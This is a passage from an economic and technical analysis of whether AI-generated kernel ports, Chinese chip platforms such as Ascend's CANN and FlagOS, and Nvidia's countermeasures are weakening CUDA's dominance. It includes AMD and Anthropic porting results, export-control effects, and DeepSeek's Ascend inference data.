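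Some tests also forbid calls to existing libraries. *Compaction-Aware Reinforcement Learning For Ascend Triton Kernel Generation* (2026) describes a system for Huawei's chips that checks each program before running it and rejects any that bypasses its Triton kernel. A kernel that relies on cuBLAS can't run on a chip that has no cuBLAS, so calling a library defeats the purpose of a port, even though it is sensible in a finished product.

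Researchers don't apply these rules consistently. *CliffCompaction* (2026) bars PyTorch's operations in its CUDA tests but allows them in its Triton tests, where it also accepts errors five times as large. Its CUDA and Triton speed-ups are therefore not comparable.

### AMD's agents

AMD reports that its GEAK agent made 16 HIP kernels 3.02 times as fast on average and 17 Triton kernels 2.22 times as fast. A general coding agent made the same kernels 2.11 and 1.25 times as fast, respectively, so AMD's specialised tools and advice helped. These figures compare new kernels with old ones on AMD's chips, so they don't measure how far AMD is behind Nvidia.

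The biggest gains seem to come from rewriting poorly written kernels. GEAK sped up a kernel for laser-scanner data by 14.46 times, where the original used one thread to scan all the points in turn. The average gain was only 6% on 12 kernels written in AMD's FlyDSL language, probably because engineers had already tuned them well.

Even a large gain on one kernel may do little for a whole program. If a kernel takes 20% of the running time and an agent doubles its speed, the running time falls by 10% and the program runs 1.11 times as fast. An infinitely fast kernel would raise that only to 1.25. AMD reports that better attention kernels improved the performance of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b by 8% to 10%. On DeepSeek V4, a new attention kernel multiplied the number of tokens per second by 2.10, so the old kernel must have taken more than half of the running time.

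AMD's newer system, Hyperloom, profiles a complete serving system, chooses what to improve, and then optimises and checks the kernels. It is open source and belongs to ROCm.AI, a set of tools that AMD (2026) introduced in July. AMD claims that Hyperloom does in hours what used to take specialists weeks, but the announcement gives no speed-up for Hyperloom alone.

AMD Skills, another part of ROCm.AI, gives AMD's own advice to coding assistants such as Claude and Codex. Models may need this help more on AMD's chips than on Nvidia's. Ouyang and colleagues attributed some of the failures in 2025 to a lack of examples, noting that CUDA made up only 0.073% of a popular collection of training code. Code for rival chips is presumably even rarer.

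### Anthropic's port to the MI355X

The strongest evidence that porting can take little engineering work comes from Anthropic. At AMD's conference in July 2026, its co-founder Tom Brown said an engineer had left Claude to work on AMD's MI355X over a weekend. In *一周末打通AMD全套适配*, an article on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, 李 reports that the team had expected a big project but needed only one engineer and one rack from AMD. By Monday, the team had a chart showing that performance had climbed throughout the weekend. 李 calls this a complete adaptation to AMD's chip and software. Shan and colleagues also write that Claude got Anthropic's internal inference software running on AMD hardware.

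Anthropic's claim to investors in November was narrower. 快科技's *NVIDIA护城河被挖！AI自己适配AMD显卡* (2026), a Chinese news article on the company's presentation before its share offering, reports that Claude Mythos Preview took about three days to reach usable performance, compared with 6 to 12 months by traditional methods, and ported or wrote nearly 100% of the kernels. A footnote limits the result to prompt processing for one Anthropic model, which excludes training, the rest of inference and full optimisation. *Anthropic says Claude Mythos slashed software work to onboard AMD GPUs* (Downing, 2026) describes the same limit. The July and November accounts probably describe the same port.

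In prompt processing, the first stage of answering a request, the model reads the whole prompt at once. This requires large matrix multiplications that keep the arithmetic units busy. The model then generates the answer one token at a time. Generation does much less arithmetic for each number it reads from memory, so it often needs different kernels. A port of prompt processing alone can still be useful, because operators can run the two stages on separate machines.

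The comparison with 6 to 12 months is less convincing. 快科技 gives that figure for adopting a new chip platform, which is a larger job than one stage of one model. "Usable" performance may also be well below the chip's limit, and the report gives no speed relative to Nvidia. Anthropic also had an advantage because it already ran its models on TPUs and Trainium. A company whose code has only run on CUDA would have more to change.

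Anthropic and AMD both benefit if this port looks successful. Tom's Hardware's *AMD to supply Anthropic with 2 gigawatts of Instinct MI450 GPUs* reports that AMD will invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic as part of the deal, and Anthropic was presenting the result to potential shareholders. But Anthropic has also agreed to use a large amount of AMD hardware, so it will bear much of the cost if the software is poor. Even with the footnote, a model that writes nearly all the kernels for a port like this in three days has removed a large part of the cost of switching.

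### Whether cheap ports can replace a standard

A common language or compiler saves developers from rewriting kernels for every chip. If an AI system can write each port in a few days, that saving matters much less. Each port can also use features specific to one chip, which a common standard tends to leave out. A buyer who wants a port can pay for it without waiting for a committee or for other firms to contribute. Cheaper ports also reduce the number of chips a buyer needs before switching saves money.

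This argument works best for kernels, because an agent can check them against a reference program known to be correct. KernelBench uses PyTorch for this. Without a reference, somebody has to define what the kernel should compute, and ports by different companies will agree only if they use the same definition. AI porting can therefore replace a shared kernel language more easily than it can replace PyTorch.

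The tests also have to be strict enough for the user's program. *CliffCompaction* accepts errors of about 1% in its CUDA kernels. Many AI models can tolerate that, but a molecular simulation that repeats a calculation millions of times probably can't. Even if an AI system ports such a simulation in a day, scientists may need months to check the result.

A consortium could supply the missing tests, with hidden inputs and the same timing rules for every brand of chip. Chip companies now do some of this separately. AMD's AgentKernelArena tests agents on AMD's GPUs, and *CompoundingKernel* (2026) cites an Nvidia leaderboard for kernels on the B200. Neither gives buyers a neutral comparison of the two companies' chips. But consortium members tend to underfund such shared work.

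Nvidia can use the same AI systems. Claude Fable wrote its record megakernel in CUDA for an Nvidia GPU, and models have more CUDA code to learn from than code for rival platforms. Rivals should still gain more at first, because their kernels have more room for improvement. If agents raised a rival's software from 60% to 85% of its chip's potential, and Nvidia's from 90% to 95%, the rival's efficiency relative to Nvidia's would rise from 67% to 89%. Once both are near their limits, AI can do little more to close the gap, and the remaining difference in performance depends on the chips.

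Agents also need a lot of hardware for testing. Shan and colleagues write that an AMD engineer working on large inference systems used to need a couple of servers, but can now run dozens of agents that each need GPUs. If 100 engineers each ran 20 agents, and each agent occupied a server with eight GPUs, they would need 16,000 GPUs. AMD planned to add about 8,000 for internal use in the second half of 2026. Simulators could reduce the need, but a start-up with a few prototype chips will struggle to run many agents at once. AMD's compiler and most of its kernels are open source, so agents can read and change them. Shan and colleagues think this leaves AMD better placed than Nvidia if it can find enough test machines.

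The companies with the best models may gain the most. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, the average speed-up ranged from 0.47 for the weakest model to 0.88 for the strongest. AMD relies partly on Anthropic for this work and has announced a multiyear collaboration to speed up its software development with Claude (*AAI 2026*, 2026). Meta has built its own system, KernelEvolve, to write kernels for the several kinds of accelerator Meta uses, according to a paper cited in *MetaKernelBench* (2026). A firm that keeps its strongest model for internal use could port its software sooner than its competitors.

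Smaller customers can rent a good model, though, and keep the kernels it writes after they stop paying, so they depend less on the AI company than CUDA users do on Nvidia. A university laboratory could more easily afford to rent a model than to hire a team of kernel experts. It would still need access to the new chip and tests thorough enough to catch a wrong answer, and old research programs often lack such tests.

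## China's software coalition under export controls

Unlike most customers, Chinese companies often can't stay with CUDA if an alternative disappoints them, because the US government limits what Nvidia may sell them and the Chinese government limits what they may import. Rival platforms in China therefore have customers who need them even while the platforms are worse than CUDA. If weak demand were the main obstacle to a common platform, one should be emerging in China.

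### What Chinese companies can buy

The United States introduced controls on advanced AI chips in 2022 and later tightened them. In April 2025 it stopped sales of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to meet the limits, and three months later it allowed them again, according to Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. In January 2026 it began considering licences for the more powerful H200, and it approved sales to ten Chinese companies. Beijing then restricted purchases more tightly than Washington did. In July it offered to let companies buy a limited number, possibly fewer than 200,000 chips in all, according to The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026). AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026) reports that about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong awaiting import approval by early November. On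 November 17 Nvidia said it had stopped shipping H200s to China, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

Scarcity has made Nvidia's chips expensive. By the end of October, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier. In the earlier invented example, a $20 million port broke even if the buyer's workload would otherwise need 4,000 Nvidia chips. If Nvidia's price tripled from $40,000 to $120,000 per chip and nothing else changed, the break-even point would fall to about 235 chips.

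Chinese companies can still use CUDA. AsiaOne reports that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500 cards, a weaker Nvidia product that complies with the export rules. They can also use Nvidia chips abroad. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that US licenses allow each company up to 100,000 chips, most of which must stay outside the mainland.

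Washington is now restricting the overseas route as well, under a rule that took effect on November 19. BIS (2026), the US export-control agency, says the rule is meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around the controls. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that exporters need a licence if they know their chips will go to a data centre that provides Chinese companies with more computing power than roughly 760 H200s. Data centres already above that threshold have 90 days to get a licence.

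### Three chip companies, three platforms

Huawei's platform for its Ascend chips is CANN (Compute Architecture for Neural Networks), which has its own interface, compiler and libraries. Huawei had a technical reason not to copy CUDA. *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis* (Shan and Patel, 2026) reports that each matrix unit in the Ascend 950PR works with two separate vector units. A kernel designed for Nvidia's multiprocessors may therefore need a different structure on that chip.

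Huawei opened CANN's source code in 2025. It published many of the components under its own licence, which permits their use only in systems with Huawei's AI processors. Outside developers can therefore read and improve these components, but other chip companies can't use them for their own hardware.

Moore Threads, a GPU vendor, has stayed much closer to CUDA. Its platform, MUSA, uses similar function names (`cudaMalloc` becomes `musaMalloc`) and includes a tool that converts CUDA source code, much as AMD's HIPIFY does. The company publishes its PyTorch backend under a permissive BSD-style licence, but in 2025 it still distributed its compiler and most of its main libraries without source code.

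Alibaba's chip unit, T-Head, also wants to make migration easy. On July 18, 2026, it announced that it was making all of SAIL, the software for its Zhenwu chips, freely available. *Alibaba targets Nvidia's dominant software ecosystem with open-source AI stack* (Cao, 2026) reports T-Head's claim that programmers could adapt SAIL to the main AI frameworks in less than seven days. Like Amazon's "no rewrite" claim for Trainium, this does not cover tuning the kernels, which would take longer.

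All three companies have opened some of their software, but mainly to attract developers to their own chips. A program written for CANN won't run on a Zhenwu chip, so a customer who leaves CUDA for one of these platforms has to port its code again to move to another.

### FlagOS as a shared layer

FlagOS is the most direct attempt to avoid this. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), a government-backed non-profit, leads the project, which supports chips from Huawei, Moore Threads, Cambricon and others. Its FlagGems library implements PyTorch operations as Triton kernels. After a developer calls `flag_gems.enable()`, PyTorch's dispatcher uses these kernels instead of its own. FlagTree extends Triton's compiler to more chips, and FlagCX passes data between chips from different makers. FlagGems and FlagCX use the Apache 2.0 licence and FlagTree uses MIT, so any chip company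 can adapt them.

FlagOS comes closest in design to what a consortium would build, and its funder sells no chips, which should reduce the free-rider problem. But it inherits Triton's need for separate tuning on each chip. It also has to persuade the companies with the largest workloads to use it, and the most prominent of them, DeepSeek, has worked directly with Huawei.

### DeepSeek's tools for Ascend

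AsiaOne's *DeepSeek partners with Huawei to develop chip programming tools* (2026) reports that on September 30, 2026, DeepSeek announced the results of its work with Huawei, including Ascend support for the kernel language TileLang. Shan and Patel list five other releases: DeepGEMM for matrix multiplication, DeepEP for communication between chips, FlashMLA for attention, TileKernels, and DeepSelect. Uko notes that the tools build on CANN, so they add to Huawei's platform without replacing it.

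Shan and Patel describe an exchange between DeepSeek and Huawei. DeepSeek has leading models but can't buy enough computing power, while Huawei has chips but no leading AI laboratory to prove what they can do, despite its own Pangu models. In terms of the earlier funding model, DeepSeek is a buyer with a stake large enough to justify paying for shared software by itself. 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek直击核心，交出了国产芯片最需要的命脉* (2026), a Chinese feature on the release, similarly describes model companies as both builders and customers of the domestic chip ecosystem.

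DeepSeek then released DeepInfer, the software that serves its models. TechNode's *DeepSeek open-sources inference framework with support for Nvidia and Huawei chips* (2026) dates the first version to October 20. The production code for Ascend followed on December 1. It has an Apache 2.0 licence and also supports Nvidia's Blackwell chips, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026).

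DeepSeek has open-sourced inference code for Ascend chips, so other companies can now copy work that each would otherwise have had to do alone. *Domestic computing shares rise as DeepSeek open-sources inference code* (Chu, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, cites an analyst who says that most serving software was tuned for CUDA, so adapting it was slow and costly for Ascend's developers. *DeepSeek开源生产级昇腾推理代码* (连, 2026) reports that DeepSeek hopes the code will help more teams use Chinese chips.

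### Running models on Ascend

DeepSeek says that Ascend 950 chips already carry substantial live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model. It supported this with data from two hours of operation, and HardverFokusz.hu's *Nyílt forráskódú lett a DeepSeek DeepInfer kódja* (2026) gives the company's comparison with an unnamed rival product:

| V4.1 Flash in production | Ascend 950 | Unnamed rival | Ascend compared with rival |
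|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt tokens processed per second, per card | 26,030 | 77,740 | 33% |
| Answer tokens generated per second, per card | 7,409 | 17,840 | 42% |
| Median wait for the first token | 277 ms | 205 ms | 35% longer |
| Revenue per card-hour at off-peak prices | 117.9 yuan | 318.1 yuan | 37% |

The wait is only 277 milliseconds for requests that average 98,440 tokens because DeepSeek reuses stored results for most of those tokens. 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek开源华为昇腾推理代码* (2026) reports that 97.2% of the input tokens were already in the cache, so the chips had to process only about 2,800 new tokens per request. A service whose users send fresh documents each time would have much longer waits.

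In the table, an Ascend card does between a third and two-fifths of the rival's work, but software may not be the main cause. The rival is probably a Blackwell chip, since DeepInfer supports those. If it is Nvidia's B200, the peak speed that Huawei announced for the Ascend 950 in 8-bit arithmetic is only about 22% of the rival's, yet the Ascend processes prompts at 33% of the rival's speed. DeepSeek would then be using a larger share of the Ascend's peak speed than of the B200's, and better software could close only part of the gap. DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in November that Huawei's technology was about two years behind, according to HardverFokusz.hu.

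In a free market, a chip this much slower would have to be very cheap. The rival's chip in the invented example runs at 37% of the speed of Nvidia's, so the buyer would need $75,700 worth of them to replace one $40,000 Nvidia chip. If Nvidia's chip cost $120,000 instead, buying the rival's chips would save $44,300. Export controls that raise the price of Nvidia's chips can therefore make a rival chip worth porting to before either the chip or its software is competitive.

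These figures are good evidence that Ascend can run a leading model commercially. They don't show how much of DeepSeek's business depends on Ascend, since "substantial" could mean a tenth of the traffic or most of it. They also come from a company that spent months adapting one model to one chip.

### Training models

Running a finished model requires a limited set of kernels, which engineers can tune for months. Training also needs kernels for the backward pass, reliable communication among thousands of chips, and tools to find small numerical errors before they ruin a long run. Researchers also change their models constantly, so they depend more on libraries that handle unfamiliar operations well.

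Huawei has shown that large training runs on Ascend are possible. In April 2025 its researchers reported training Pangu Ultra, a model with 135 billion parameters, on 13.2 trillion tokens with 8,192 Ascend chips. But Huawei could draw on the engineers who built the chip and CANN. In August 2025 the Financial Times reported that DeepSeek had tried to train a model on Ascend, met persistent technical problems and gone back to Nvidia for training.

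China's import policy suggests that the gap remained in 2026. According to AsiaOne, officials were willing to let companies buy some H200s for training but wanted them to favour Chinese chips for running models. AsiaOne adds that the H200 is especially useful for training when used with Nvidia's software. Analysts in *Game-changer?* (Feng, 2026) likewise saw the July decision as temporary relief for a training bottleneck. Shan and Patel expect DeepSeek to use mainly Huawei's platform by 2027 or 2028. If Washington refuses most licences under the new remote-access rule, Chinese laboratories will have a stronger reason to train on domestic chips as well.

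### One platform or several

The best evidence for convergence is in the upper layers. DeepInfer serves the same model on Nvidia's and Huawei's chips. TileLang and Triton let developers write kernels in languages that no Chinese chip company owns, and FlagOS gives smaller chip companies a ready-made library. A customer who works only in PyTorch may eventually notice little difference between the chips.

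At the lower levels of the software stack, the platforms remain separate. CANN, MUSA and SAIL each have their own compiler and libraries, and CANN's licence keeps competitors from building on much of it. Even DeepSeek, which wants the same model to run on both Nvidia's and Huawei's chips, keeps the Ascend versions of DeepGEMM and DeepEP in separate repositories.

Huawei's own chips vary too. Shan and Patel found many variants of the Ascend 950 with different numbers of cores, amounts of memory and cache sizes. Some may exist only for testing, but others exist because Huawei sells chips weakened by manufacturing defects as separate models. Kernels may therefore need retuning even within the Ascend 950 range.

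So far, forced demand has produced several rival platforms with some shared software on top. Katz and Shapiro's model helps explain why. Export controls weaken the incumbent, but they don't change the incentives of the firms competing to replace it. Huawei is the largest Chinese seller and stands to lose most if customers can easily move to Moore Threads or T-Head. Smaller companies have more to gain from a common layer, but they also hope to keep their customers.

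Beijing could push Chinese chipmakers towards a common software platform by making compatibility a condition of public contracts. Its import limits favour any Chinese chips and leave the choice of platform to buyers. A long shortage may even keep the platforms separate, since a company that can sell every chip it makes has little need to make them compatible with anyone else's.

### Buyers outside China

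T-Head has aimed SAIL at international developers, and TechNode reported on December 1 that Huawei Cloud was taking an Ascend 950 computing service overseas. But most buyers who can get Nvidia's or AMD's chips have little reason to accept slower chips with less familiar software.

There are legal risks as well. In May 2025 the US Commerce Department warned that using several earlier Ascend chips without permission could violate American export controls. Huawei, Moore Threads and BAAI are also on the US Entity List, a trade blacklist. The listing doesn't forbid foreigners to use their published code, but it may discourage large companies from depending on them.

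Washington may still create some foreign customers for Huawei. The November rule also requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for certain American-owned buyers. Morrison Foerster attributes the requirement to fears that the chips would end up in China. A local cloud company that waits months for permission to import Nvidia's chips could find an Ascend service more attractive, if Huawei has chips to spare.

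The shared software has better prospects abroad than the chips, because anyone can use it without buying Chinese hardware. TileLang already runs on Nvidia's and AMD's GPUs, and DeepInfer's licence lets a company in Brazil or Germany use it on Blackwell. If such a company later wanted to try Ascend, it would have less code to rewrite but would still depend on CANN, which Huawei controls.

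## How Nvidia responds

In China, two governments limit what Nvidia can sell. Elsewhere, it has to keep its customers by its own efforts. Besides maintaining CUDA, it now competes by selling whole racks of chips, where rivals' software is weakest. It has also restricted some uses of its platform and opened others, sometimes to companies that are trying to replace it.

### From one machine to dozens

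AMD has nearly caught up with Nvidia on some single-machine tests, and Shan and colleagues argue that Nvidia's main advantage is now in running one model across many chips. Two techniques account for much of that advantage.

Disaggregated inference uses some chips to read prompts and others to generate answers. On a shared chip, one user's long prompt can delay other users' answers. Separating the two jobs also lets an operator choose how many chips to assign to each.

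The first group of machines then sends its results to the second. DeepSeek-R1 stores 576 numbers for each token in each of its 61 layers, so a prompt of 8,192 tokens produces about 288 MB at one byte per number, close to the 290 MB that Shan and colleagues estimate. At the 341 gigabits a second that AMD has reached between two machines, the transfer takes about 7 milliseconds. That delay is short for one user, but a busy service makes these transfers constantly, and the software has to schedule them around everything else.

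The second technique takes advantage of how most large models are now built. Many of their layers contain a large number of small networks, called experts, and each token uses only a few of them. DeepSeek-R1 has 256 experts in each such layer and selects eight per token. Suppose each GPU is generating answers for 64 users, one token at a time:

| | Experts spread over 8 GPUs | Experts spread over 64 GPUs |
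|---|---|---|
| Experts per GPU in each layer | 32 | 4 |
| Tokens processed together | 512 | 4,096 |
| Average tokens per expert | 16 | 128 |
| Memory for experts on each GPU, at 8 bits | 82 GB | 10 GB |

Each GPU does the same amount of arithmetic in both cases, but with 64 GPUs it reads an eighth as many weights from memory. It also has about 71 GB more free memory, enough for the stored results of nearly 250 prompts like the one above. The mechanism is sound, and in the best case Nvidia reports, spreading DeepSeek-V3.2's experts over 16 or 32 GPUs instead of 4 or 8 produced 2.28 times as many answer tokens per GPU.

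Spreading the experts across GPUs helps only if the links between them are very fast. Every token has to travel to its experts and back in each of the 58 layers that have them, which makes 116 exchanges for one new token. Nvidia designed its own switch chip to suit a rack of 72 GPUs. AMD has to buy switches from Broadcom for its Helios rack, and uses only 432 of the 512 lanes on each.

Nvidia has since divided the work more finely. Its racks can now include the Groq 3 LPX, a chip that handles the expert layers during answer generation while GPUs handle attention. In Stratechery's *An Interview with Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang About Accelerated Computing*, Huang disagreed that announcements such as the Groq acquisition were a change of approach. AMD is working with Cerebras on a similar split between processing prompts and generating answers.

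Nvidia has also reacted quickly to rivals' hardware. When AMD promised that its MI455X would have more memory bandwidth than Nvidia's next chip, Rubin, Nvidia told its suppliers to make memory that runs well above the speed in the industry specification. Rubin now has a bandwidth of 22 TB a second with eight stacks of memory, while the MI455X has 23.3 with twelve. The change delayed production for a while, and Nvidia could take that risk without asking anyone else to share it.

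This shift strengthens Nvidia mainly with large operators, which are also the customers best able to afford leaving CUDA. A laboratory that runs a small model on one machine gains nothing from spreading experts over 64 GPUs, so AMD's progress on single machines matters more to it.

### Why optimizations fail together

Each optimization changes something that other parts of the software may depend on, such as the number format, which GPU holds which data, or how many tokens arrive at once. A kernel that passes thorough tests under one set of conditions can still fail under another.

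One of AMD's kernels for four-bit numbers had a bug of this kind. It added partial results into an area of memory without first setting it to zero, so the answer was wrong if an earlier operation had left numbers there. In one configuration with few simultaneous requests, the model wrote fluent answers but scored zero on a mathematics test. AMD fixed the bug in June 2026.

Shan and colleagues found another failure when they combined disaggregated inference with a method in which each GPU handles attention for its own group of users. Before March 2026, DeepSeek-R1 scored close to zero with both methods and above 95% with disaggregated inference alone. AMD has since fixed this failure also, but not the drop in accuracy at 64 simultaneous requests described earlier. It attributes that drop to rare numerical cases and declined to prioritize a fix.

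If an operator can choose among four models, four number formats, four ways of dividing the work, four network layouts and four methods of guessing several tokens ahead, there are 1,024 combinations, which is too many to test in practice. Nvidia can test far more of them than AMD because its internal clusters are much larger.

AMD has still narrowed the gap considerably. Shan and colleagues date open software that combined disaggregation with widely spread experts on Nvidia's GPUs to early 2024. AMD first published instructions for doing so in January 2026. By July, it had tested some models across four machines, and its software for MiniMax M3 was competitive soon after the model's release. But engineers had to turn off a feature that replays a recorded series of kernel launches in one configuration of another model, Kimi, and they excluded a second configuration after a memory fault.

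Helios was further behind. Its software could run some models on one machine and had part of what disaggregation needs, but it couldn't yet spread experts across machines. Five or six engineers were responsible for most of AMD's communication library, MoRI, including the planned Helios support. Adding members to a consortium would not solve this unless they supplied engineers and machines for testing the whole system.

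Nvidia isn't always quick either. Shan and colleagues think it needs to remove layers of internal approval if it wants to defend its lead.

### The licence clause on translation

Nvidia also uses its licence to make CUDA harder to copy. One clause forbids users to reverse engineer the output of its development tools "for the purpose of translating such output artifacts to target a non-NVIDIA platform". The clause had been in the online licence since 2021, but many developers noticed it only in 2024, after it appeared in the files installed with CUDA.

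The word "output" matters because it covers the PTX or machine code that Nvidia's compiler produces from a program. The clause is therefore most relevant to tools like ZLUDA, which translate finished applications. HIPIFY and SCALE start from the developer's source code, so the clause gives Nvidia a weaker argument against them, though other terms in the licence might still apply to anyone who uses Nvidia's libraries or headers.

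Nvidia is not known to have sued anyone under the clause, so no court has settled how far it reaches. The clause can still discourage rivals. A large company deciding whether to fund a translator has to weigh the risk of a lawsuit against a modest gain, and a volunteer has little money to fight one. Customers also hesitate to build a product on software that might end up in a legal dispute.

### CUDA Tile

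Nvidia answered Triton in December 2025 with CUDA Tile, which brings the same block-based style to CUDA. The addition kernel looks like this in cuTile, its Python version:

```
import cuda.tile as ct

@ct.kernel
def add(x, y, sum, size: ct.Constant[int]):
    i = ct.bid(0)
    a = ct.load(x, index=(i,), shape=(size,))
    b = ct.load(y, index=(i,), shape=(size,))
    ct.store(sum, index=(i,), tile=a + b)
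```

Copy 2 of the program loads tile 2 of each list, adds the two tiles and stores the result. The programmer needs only the tile number here, instead of calculating the individual positions as in Triton.

A new intermediate representation, Tile IR, sits underneath and works alongside PTX. PTX describes what each thread does, which makes it hard for a compiler to reorganise a PTX program for a chip with different matrix units. Tile IR keeps tiles whole, so Nvidia's compiler can map them to the units of each new generation. If this works well, experts will have fewer kernels to rewrite when Nvidia changes its hardware, and developers will have one less reason to try Triton.

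Nvidia published the source code for Tile IR's MLIR dialect but kept the compiler that turns it into machine code closed. A rival could in principle write its own compiler for the same representation. Tile programs should be easier to move to AMD's chips than PTX programs, since tile programs don't assume 32 threads in a warp. But Nvidia would still decide what Tile IR contains, so a rival that adopted it would have the same problem as one that copied the rest of CUDA.

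### Letting other chips in

Nvidia has widened the range of CPUs that work with its GPUs. CUDA programs already ran on machines with x86 or Arm CPUs, and in 2025 Nvidia said it would support RISC-V, an open instruction set popular with Chinese chip designers. The CPU can come from another company, but the kernels still run on an Nvidia GPU.

In May 2025, Nvidia announced NVLink Fusion, which lets other companies attach their own CPUs or accelerators to NVLink, the fast connection between Nvidia's chips. A cloud company can then use its own accelerator and still buy Nvidia's switches, racks and other components. The company gives up some independence but doesn't have to design a whole rack from scratch.

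The programme has also drawn in members of UALink, the consortium developing an open alternative to NVLink. Amazon sits on UALink's board but said in December 2025 that its Trainium4 chip would support NVLink Fusion. Intel helped to found UALink. In September 2025 Nvidia agreed to invest $5 billion in Intel, which will make CPUs that connect through NVLink. Neither company had to leave UALink, but each now depends less on its success.

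Nvidia's open-source projects show a similar mixture of openness and control. In 2025 Nvidia refused to help AMD adapt AMD's version of one communication library to planned changes. A year later the maintainers of NIXL, Nvidia's library for moving stored prompt results between machines, said publicly that they would accept AMD's code, as they had already accepted code for Amazon's Trainium. AMD had been maintaining a separate copy of NIXL, called RIXL, for its own GPUs.

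Shan and colleagues put AMD and Nvidia in touch. AMD submitted its first changes on May 15, 2026, and Nvidia's maintainers merged them on June 4, after checking that the changes did not affect CUDA users. AMD support is off by default. This work produced the transfer speed of 341 gigabits a second between AMD machines.

AMD no longer has to maintain its own copy, and Nvidia gets a library that more inference software will use. But in July NIXL still had no automated tests on AMD GPUs. Without them, a change by an Nvidia engineer could break AMD support, and a customer might be the first to notice.

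### A seat at the rivals' table

Nvidia belongs to several groups whose standards compete with parts of CUDA. It has long been active in Khronos, and its engineers have helped add parallel programming to standard C++. A standard developed without Nvidia's expertise would probably be worse, and one that didn't run on its GPUs would exclude most of the market.

Vulkan, Khronos's standard for graphics and general computing, illustrates both the benefit and the delay. In 2019 Nvidia published an extension that let Vulkan programs use the matrix units in its chips. Khronos released a version for all vendors in 2023, which gave developers a portable way to use such units. CUDA users had been using Nvidia's since the company introduced them about six years earlier.

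The delay doesn't prove that Nvidia obstructed anything. Other vendors needed time to build similar hardware, and a committee can't sensibly standardise a feature before it knows what the vendors' versions have in common. But an incumbent loses little while members argue, and its objections can be technically sound and commercially useful. Microsoft was in a similar position when it sat on the board that governed OpenGL while promoting its own Direct3D.

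A consortium can reduce this risk without excluding the incumbent. For example, it could approve a feature once two independent implementations pass the tests, instead of waiting for every member to agree.

### Why networks are easier to standardise

Networking consortia have recently done better than the groups writing accelerator software. Ultra Ethernet connects machines across a data centre, and UALink connects accelerators within a rack or a small group of racks. AMD, Intel, Meta and Microsoft helped found both.

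The Ultra Ethernet Consortium began in July 2023 and published version 1.0 of its specification in June 2025. That is almost as long as the average internet standard took in Simcoe's study. UALink took less than a year, from May 2024 to April 2025. It could start from an interconnect that AMD had already developed, just as Khronos started from Apple's draft of OpenCL.

AI training produces a few huge streams of data, and a conventional network usually sends each stream along one path, so two streams may share a congested path while other paths are idle. Ultra Ethernet can spread the packets of one stream over many paths. They arrive out of order, so the network card writes each packet directly to its place in the GPU's memory and requests only the missing ones again. With the older method, if packet 5 of 100 is lost, the sender may have to resend all 96 packets from packet 5 onward.

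AMD's Vulcano network card follows the Ultra Ethernet standard. Nvidia solves the same problem with its own cards and switches, although it has also joined the Ultra Ethernet consortium. UALink products are less developed. Helios carries UALink's messages over Ethernet because dedicated UALink switches weren't ready in time.

A third effort, Multipath Reliable Connection, has moved faster. OpenAI published this protocol, which also spreads packets over many paths, in 2026. It had developed the protocol with AMD, Broadcom, Intel, Microsoft and Nvidia, and was already using it in some of its largest training clusters. OpenAI buys from several of these companies, so it had a clear need and the power to make competitors cooperate.

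A protocol of this kind requires companies to agree on much less than a replacement for CUDA would. It specifies the messages that two devices exchange and leaves each company free to design its own chip. If one device handles a message incorrectly, the connection fails and engineers can tell which device is at fault. An OpenCL driver, by contrast, can pass every conformance test and still be too slow to use. Application programmers also don't have to rewrite their code, because libraries such as NCCL handle communication over the network.

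A better network between machines makes a large cluster of GPUs more useful, so Nvidia can share a protocol there without making its GPUs easier to replace. It has stayed out of UALink, which competes directly with NVLink. The pattern has an exception, since Nvidia joined a group in October 2025 that is adapting Ethernet for use within racks. Even so, a consortium should expect more help from Nvidia with standards that complement its GPUs than with those that replace part of its platform.

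### Paying for demand

Nvidia has used its profits to support the companies that buy its chips. *Chipping away at the myth of the indispensable company* (Henriques, 2026) reports that Nvidia's equity stakes have grown from about $7 billion to $99 billion. Nvidia has also conditionally guaranteed up to $105 billion in leases for an OpenAI campus in Ohio and backed as much as $125 billion of a financing programme for AI infrastructure. The two commitments could total $230 billion, about twice Nvidia's revenue in its latest quarter.

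AMD gives customers shares for buying its chips, while Nvidia's guarantees help customers borrow, which is valuable to a young cloud company that can't raise the money alone. No software consortium could offer either. But Nvidia could lose money on the guarantees if its customers fail, and it has already become more cautious, halving its initial commitment to OpenAI and pausing some of its support for cloud companies in late August 2026.

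Nvidia is also funding AI models that anyone can download. It plans to spend $26 billion on them over five years, partly to keep developers on its hardware, according to The Decoder's *Nvidia steps into the open-source AI gap*. That averages $5.2 billion a year, or about 1% of its annual revenue at the latest quarterly rate.

*Open-source AI without Jensen* (Lambert, 2026) explains why Nvidia supports open models. If a few companies control the best models, they can design their own chips and reduce Nvidia's profits. Open models let thousands of smaller firms run AI themselves, and few of these firms could afford to design a chip or port a lot of code. Like CUDA, open models complement Nvidia's GPUs.

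Open models can also help Nvidia's rivals, since anyone may adapt them to a TPU or an AMD GPU. But Nvidia will presumably choose dimensions and number formats that suit its own chips, and other companies will have to tune their software around those choices.

### Antitrust inquiries

Competition authorities could limit some of these tactics, but by the end of 2025 none of the four main authorities looking at Nvidia had publicly charged it over CUDA. France's competition authority had addressed CUDA most directly. It raided Nvidia's local offices in September 2023, and in a 2024 opinion on generative AI it expressed concern about the industry's dependence on CUDA. Reuters reported in July 2024 that the authority was preparing charges.

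News reports in 2024 described a US Justice Department inquiry into whether Nvidia made it hard for customers to switch and penalised those who bought from rivals. Nvidia denied a report that it had received a subpoena. In December 2024, the European Commission unconditionally approved Nvidia's purchase of Run:ai, whose software shares GPUs among many jobs.

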